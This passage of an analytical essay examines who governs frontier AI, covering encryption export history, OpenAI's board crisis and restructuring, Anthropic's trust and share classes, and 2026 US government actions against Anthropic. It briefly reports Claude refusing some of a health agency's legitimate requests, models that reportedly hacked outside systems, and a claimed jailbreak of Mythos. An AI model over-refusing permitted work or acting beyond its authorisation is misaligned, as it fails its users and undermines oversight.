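The new export rules came out in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe them as the result of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, which the industry saw as a victory. The rules also freed open-source code, so Mozilla could plan to include secure connections as a standard feature of its free web browser. Diffie and Landau later wrote in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the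 old controls did not return after the terrorist attacks of 2001, although much else in American security policy changed.

From the announcement of the Clipper chip to the new export rules, the dispute lasted almost seven years.

### Who changed the outcome

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had been involved in key escrow, including officials, company representatives and privacy campaigners. They conclude that the policy failed mainly because companies argued that they would lose foreign customers. On paper, the security agencies and the departments that issued licences had looked like the bodies that would decide.

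Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said that industry was the biggest factor. He also recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the court cases as relevant. Interviewees thought PGP didn't worry policymakers much because it was too difficult for most people to use. Blaze's discovery probably wasn't decisive either, since key escrow lasted about three more years.

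Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s, said that nobody looked closely at the industry's claim about lost sales, and that nobody relied on the NSA for market research. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, officials had the right to decide but depended on the companies to tell them what foreign buyers would accept. The companies had some evidence that foreign customers could plausibly buy elsewhere, since a trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones.

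The interviews are limited evidence because they rely on eleven people's memories three decades later, and the eleven did not all agree. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings were the main cause. The interviews were also about key escrow, which ended around 1997, not the export decision two years later. By September 1999 the government had lost the Bernstein appeal, and 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to lift the controls. Congress never passed it, but the White House may have acted partly to avoid being forced to. Courts and legislators could therefore have mattered more in the export decision than in the end of key escrow.

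The engineers who wrote standards played a smaller part in the political defeat than in what followed, when they built encryption into ordinary web browsing so that people could use it without having to understand it. The NSA then looked for other ways to read encrypted communications. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the agency had deliberately weakened an international encryption standard.

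The export rules also had unintended effects. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the weak keys that companies had created for export in the 1990s. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they did not stop determined users from getting it.

### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer's study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI, and because they differ enough to offer different lessons. He summarises the history of each and lists how it resembles and differs from generative AI.

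One theme is whether researchers can agree on norms. In the early 1970s biologists worried that new ways of combining DNA might create dangerous microbes. They voluntarily stopped some experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which the work could resume. Agreement was harder to reach on editing human embryos, which raised ethical as well as technical questions, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite warnings. Vermeer adds that a 2023 call to pause AI research failed immediately and that many of its signatories ignored it.

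Governments can control physical things, such as uranium, much more easily than knowledge or software. Cooperation between public and private bodies worked for the early internet but broke down over encryption.

The table gives some of Vermeer's ratings and the conditions under which he thinks each technology would be a useful guide.

| Technology | Serious security or safety risks | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control | Useful guide if AI is... |
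|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | very dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor |
| Internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | a minimal risk to people and national security |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | dangerous but easy to develop; mainly a warning against aggressive controls |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | dangerous but easy to develop, with researchers able to agree on rules |

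The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the four cases were chosen because people already cite them, so they aren't a representative sample of technologies. More importantly for predicting who will hold power, Vermeer asks which kind of governance would suit AI, and governments don't always choose the most suitable kind. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption as a weapon for years, although encryption doesn't depend on a material like uranium that a government can guard. It has since put export controls on AI chips and, in 2026, issued an export order on AI models.

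### Choosing between the bomb and the internet

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb will expect governments to take charge, while those who compare it to the internet will expect companies and engineers to. Which comparison fits better depends partly on whether the best AI models stay expensive. If only a few organisations can afford to train them, a government can find those few and give them orders. But Vermeer warns that controlling hardware may not work if people can train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

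The newest models might cost more every year while last year's abilities become cheap. Governments and a few companies would then decide what happens at the frontier, where an intelligence explosion would probably start. But if the main danger were an ability that older models already had, such as helping to design a weapon, they would have much less control over it.

Companies' ability to keep their models secret also matters, probably more than secrecy did for the bomb. A stolen bomb design was useless without fissile material, but someone who steals a trained model skips the most expensive step, training, and needs only computers to run it. Free-speech law might not protect people who publish a stolen or open model. The Bernstein judges stressed that people write source code for other people to read, but a trained model consists largely of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

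Even with these facts settled, the speed of events could change who wins. The export rules stayed in force, with some loosening, while companies lobbied and Bernstein's case went through the courts. If the important events had been over within a year of the Clipper announcement, the security agencies would have prevailed on exports.

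## OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust: who controls an AI company

Private companies are building frontier AI, so anyone who can overrule a company's chief executive could matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given part of that power to people who are supposed to put a public mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

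### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors and employees could share in the profits, up to a limit, but could not elect the board. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, had no seat on the board.

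On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had prepared in secret because they expected Altman to work against them if he found out. As a result, they had not won over Microsoft or the staff beforehand.

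Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused, and on Sunday night it hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, to replace him. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 signed, out of a staff that Fortune (2026) puts at 770. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

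Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

No court overturned the dismissal, and a law firm that later reviewed it concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. They had formal authority over who ran OpenAI, but they lacked real authority. Their main problem was that they could not make 700 people work for a new chief executive, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model the main problem is a lack of information.

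Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' threat to resign, because without it they would have had to find another employer with enough computing power to continue the work. Their letter also strengthened Microsoft's threat, since Microsoft would otherwise have gained only two executives and kept a large investment in a damaged company. Investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt, so it is hard to tell how much of the employees' support for Altman was loyalty.

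The episode is weaker evidence about safety disputes. Fortune says the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns, but the law firm blamed a breakdown in trust (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More employees might have sided with the board if the directors had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous. The board's defeat was also only partial. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors, kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board until March 2024.

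### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost control of the business. But a charity cannot simply give up valuable assets, and in the United States the attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce this rule. Delaware's attorney general had a say because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because it was based there.

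In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring closed that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The foundation has much more control than its 26% stake would suggest. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Both states wanted some separation between the two boards. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's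 board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 with no vote on the commercial one.

Few forecasts of who would govern AI mentioned state attorneys general. Their power over OpenAI came from charity law, which legislators wrote without AI in mind. To foresee their role, a forecaster in 2015 would have had to guess that a leading AI company would start as a charity and later want to stop being one. The attorneys general probably did matter, because OpenAI changed its published plan after talking to them. The final settlement came about ten months after the first plan.

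Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued to stop the conversion. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the lawsuit was pending, and the restructuring closed before the case reached trial. The foundation was still in control in November 2026. Musk had money and lawyers, but the attorneys general had legal standing to protect the charity's assets and could negotiate terms without waiting for a trial.

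Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she doubts that outsiders can judge how well it works, because OpenAI has to publish so little. She also said it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" on the company's board, where many of the foundation's directors also sit.

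Day to day, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though he can delegate the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group of staff first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The foundation's committee can overrule him, but only if it notices a problem, understands it and is willing to act.

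### Anthropic's two special shares

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and designed its governance with powerful AI in mind. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of transformative AI. The trust has places for five trustees, who are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. Its power has grown, starting from a plan for the trustees to choose one of five directors at first and three later (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Since February 2026 they have had the right to choose four of seven.

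Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator. The statement sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, with a single share | No |
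| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors, with a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. With 50.1% of it, the founders win whenever they agree among themselves. Issuing more stock cannot dilute their share of the vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra voting power.

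Large investors have less say than they would in most companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, and neither carries a general vote. But both companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity, which gives them contractual rights that their shares do not. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in 2023 did not depend on a vote either.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two ways the founders' control can lapse. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears permanently once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Giving away their wealth does not count as leaving. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their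 stake, and they could part with 98% and keep control. After the special share is gone, the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so new owners could not replace all the directors at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers.

The trust's share has no expiry date. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled. The chairman was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

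### How firm the trust's majority is

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but it does not have full control over one of them. When it chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. Reuters adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

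If the employees sided with the founders over that seat, the trust would have three directors of its own choosing, the founders would have three, and the seventh would be someone the employees preferred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good general governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

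The trust has not always used its power. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale. During those months the trust had a majority of seats, but because one was empty, Amodei could have decided any vote that split along those lines.

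An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised a more basic worry, that shareholders could amend or abolish the trust. loops found nothing in the charter that would let them do so without the trustees' consent. But a separate agreement also governs the trust. Anthropic had not published it when loops wrote in early October, and loops presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

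### What a test would look like

The trust has never publicly fought the founders over a decision that would cost the company a lot of money. Suppose Anthropic has a model that would bring in large revenues, and the founders want to release it but the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees cannot directly forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can give advice and choose directors.

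The trustees would therefore have to learn of the danger in time. The charter described by loops entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trustees do not work inside the company. They would then have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them, which could trigger an employee vote over one seat. The new majority would have to order the delay, and dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused. Finally, employees would have to stay and carry out the order, the step at which OpenAI's board failed.

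It isn't clear that a decision about a release would go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the directors on such a decision. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

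Anthropic's founders might drop a plan because they expect the trust's directors to oppose it, and outsiders would never hear of the disagreement. The absence of a public fight is therefore weak evidence that the trust has no influence.

### Staff as a check

In 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to fire the chief executive, and within days employees used their power to restore him and remove the people overseeing him. Some people may reasonably think of staff as the stronger check on an AI company, because they know what the models can do and the company needs them. But in that case staff were supporting their leader, and they have had less success when they object to their leaders' decisions on safety.

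On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story appeared while Altman was giving the main speech at a product launch (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

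By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left in September, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk around that time.

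A resignation over safety gives outsiders information that regulators or journalists may act on. It doesn't stop a release, and it leaves the company with one fewer person inclined to object. OpenAI employees' 2023 letter worked because nearly all of them signed it within a few days and had another job waiting. Employees are less likely to be that united over a safety dispute, since many will disagree about the danger and most will lose money if a product is late.

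Anthropic's employees also have a formal role, because they vote on the designated seat. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, they could decide who controls the board. The OpenAI case suggests they would favour the leaders they work with every day over trustees they rarely meet. But many of them chose Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, which could change how they vote.

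### Whether these structures would hold if progress were very fast

Speed is one clear advantage boards have in an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in a day, whereas the attorneys general needed months and export rules on encryption took years to change. Boards can use powers they already have, so nobody has to pass a law first. Anthropic's directors also have some legal protection if they give up profit for safety. Public shareholders cannot vote them out for doing so, and the company told shareholders this before they bought their shares.

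OpenAI's board also made mistakes that another board could avoid. It had no detailed public explanation ready and no replacement whom the staff would accept. A board that explained its reasons and had secured the support of the company's main suppliers in advance might have kept its decision in place. Its successors are in a stronger position because an agreement with a state government sets out a committee's right to halt a release.

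But if a few months' delay meant falling a generation behind, founders, staff and investors would all have more reason to resist one. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that the company will not slow down on its own. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due within a year, mostly for computing, and it needs revenue to meet them. Trustees and outside directors would depend on management for information, which would go out of date faster.

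The second set of considerations seems stronger when a board has to act against its own management. A trust or a safety committee could still help leaders who already wanted to slow down, by protecting them from shareholders. It would be less useful against leaders who wanted to go faster, especially if the staff agreed with them.

Automation could change this balance by making employees easier to replace. If AI came to do nearly all of a company's research, a threat by nine-tenths of the staff to resign would be much weaker. A board could then more easily replace a chief executive against the staff's wishes, if it controlled access to the models and the computers they run on. But a chief executive who controlled that access could ignore both the staff and the board.

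## The United States government and Anthropic in 2026

Governments, as well as internal boards and trusts, can constrain an AI company. In 2026 the US government constrained Anthropic twice, using laws that Congress had written to address other problems. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to shut Anthropic out of military work after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company cut off all its customers to comply.

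### Two limits on military use

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history of the first dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

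The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

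Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

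Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke the terms. The Pentagon therefore already had real authority over what Claude did on its systems, but it wanted the formal right as well.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the military, its partners or any other agency. He said the government might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

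### The president's directive and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company.

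The second part of Hegseth's post was more dangerous for Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the military and Anthropic.

Civilian agencies obeyed the president quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and on Monday the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

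The formal paperwork came after the posts. On 2 March, the next working day, Michael completed a four-page memo on the danger Anthropic posed. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

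Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2010 | 2018 |
| The risk it describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" technology the government buys |
| Effect on Anthropic | No part in contracts for national security systems | No work for the Pentagon, as contractor or subcontractor |
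| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: suspended | 8 April: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful |

Neither law was an obvious tool for a contract dispute. Congress passed the first because it feared that the global electronics trade had exposed military systems to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

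### The emergency rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. It suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

The other designation stayed in force because a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it on 8 April (*Order*, 2026). The judges did not decide whether it was lawful. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent, so they compared the harm each side would suffer in the months before a decision. They thought Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, though they noted that the dispute had also brought it favourable publicity and app downloads. But suspending the designation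 would force the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier during an active conflict, and the judges gave that more weight. They put the case on a fast schedule.

The D.C. Circuit judges also described the designation more narrowly than Hegseth had. Contractors could not use Anthropic for their Pentagon work, but they could still use Claude for other customers. The general ban on doing business with Anthropic was no longer in effect.

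### Why the two courts disagreed

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had not spoken.

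Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to assess their motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo, had treated the company's dealings with the press as part of the danger. The posts came a day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone had written a risk assessment. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised no supply chain concern.

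The judge also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order the wider boycott. The only claim Anthropic lost outright was that the president had exceeded his powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

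The Pentagon responded that the label stood. This was correct in one respect, because Lin had no power over the designation under section 4713. Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing security work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

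The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law concerns hostile actors with bad intentions. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority chose a neutral dictionary meaning: to skilfully arrange, operate or control. On this reading, a company can be a risk whatever its motives, because the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

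Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same words as covering deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a contractual limit that the department finds unreasonable. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law describes.

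The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, and the one before Lin requires an "adversary". But they also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which Lin had accepted on much the same facts. The majority gave the department more deference because the case involved national security. Lin agreed that the government is owed deference, but she thought its behaviour contradicted its stated fears.

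As of late November, the September decision was the latest ruling on the designations, and Lin's ruling also remained in effect. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026) supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that Congress's own statements about the law do not fit the dictionary meaning the judges chose. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

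### The security case and the charge of retaliation

The government has some grounds for concern. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise it and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Safeguards can also unintentionally obstruct government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

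The case for fearing sabotage specifically is much weaker. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Updating a model means replacing it entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each replacement first. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case rested on distrust of the company.

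Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with this distrust, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential. But a government can badly want a supplier's product and still doubt that the supplier will always provide it, so the threat and the label could both have come from a worry about dependence.

A worry about dependence on Anthropic would justify finding another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. But this worry does not explain why a civilian housing agency had to delete Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the Army should not use it to write invoices. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for the president's directive and the boycott, and weaker for the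 decision to stop buying Claude.

The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, and according to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

### What each body changed

As a customer, the Pentagon was able to switch away from Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete. It could probably have done this without any designation, by ending its contracts in the ordinary way.

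Lin's injunction made more difference to the rest of Anthropic's business. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company in alarm, and contractors had begun looking for alternatives. Anthropic itself estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The injunction came 27 days after the posts, early enough to prevent most of the losses, though nobody can know how many customers would have left without it.

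Anthropic's refusal probably had less effect on what the military can do with AI. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement contained safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". If several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal mostly determines who gets the contract. A joint refusal would have been harder to get around. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities.

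The White House then made the demand general policy. On 5 June it issued a national security directive requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive may be easier to defend in court than the February posts because it applies to every supplier and does not single one out for its opinions.

Congress had written both supply chain laws, but it had little part in the dispute. By late July a defence bill contained language that would forbid labelling an American company a risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a hearing in Lin's court.

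### A voluntary order, then a compulsory one

The second dispute was about who may use a model. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House notes that an earlier version reportedly set the period at 90 days, which officials shortened after lobbying. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not create a licensing system. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had pressed for this because he thought licensing would let the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

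Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that export controls now applied to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* on the order cites an administration official who said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release and it did not, so they used the export rules.

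The official did not name the company that gave the warning, but it was apparently Amazon. If so, an investor without general voting rights helped prompt the most drastic action any government had taken against one of Anthropic's models. Amazon could not order the release to stop, but it had information that officials lacked, and they took it seriously. The government still made the decision, and another administration might have asked for more tests first.

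### How an export rule reaches users at home

Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, because that person could take it home. Officials call this a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, but an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa is not.

Lutnick's letter used the same idea. It required Anthropic to get a licence for exports, re-exports and domestic transfers, and it covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic risked financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

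The order applied to foreigners, so Americans in the United States could still legally use Fable 5. But to cut off only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including the foreign staff of its American corporate customers. It could not separate its users that quickly, so late that night it cut off both models for all customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

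Applying export rules to a model that people use online was also a large step, because the Commerce Department had generally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export. Someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model. The encryption programs of the 1990s escaped export controls partly because people could copy and keep them. Such controls work much better on a model that a company keeps on its own computers, because the company can switch it off for everyone.

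### Eighteen days

The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. This is the main argument for the order. If a model can find software weaknesses faster than people can repair them, even a short delay gives defenders time to fix the most important systems before attackers can use the model.

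The restrictions ended within weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the order. The next day Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards, was available to the public worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited while Anthropic and the government worked out which foreign partners could have it.

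Chatham House criticises how the government did this. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. The order also shut out security specialists in allied countries, who could have used the model to protect their own systems. Markets and allies could not tell what the government would do next. Holding a model back just before release also does not slow development of the next one.

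Axios pointed out that the Pentagon considered Anthropic's models too dangerous for the government to use, while the Commerce Department considered them too dangerous for foreigners. These judgements are compatible, since the Pentagon was judging Anthropic's reliability as a supplier and the Commerce Department the power of its models, but they did not come from a single policy.

### De facto licensing

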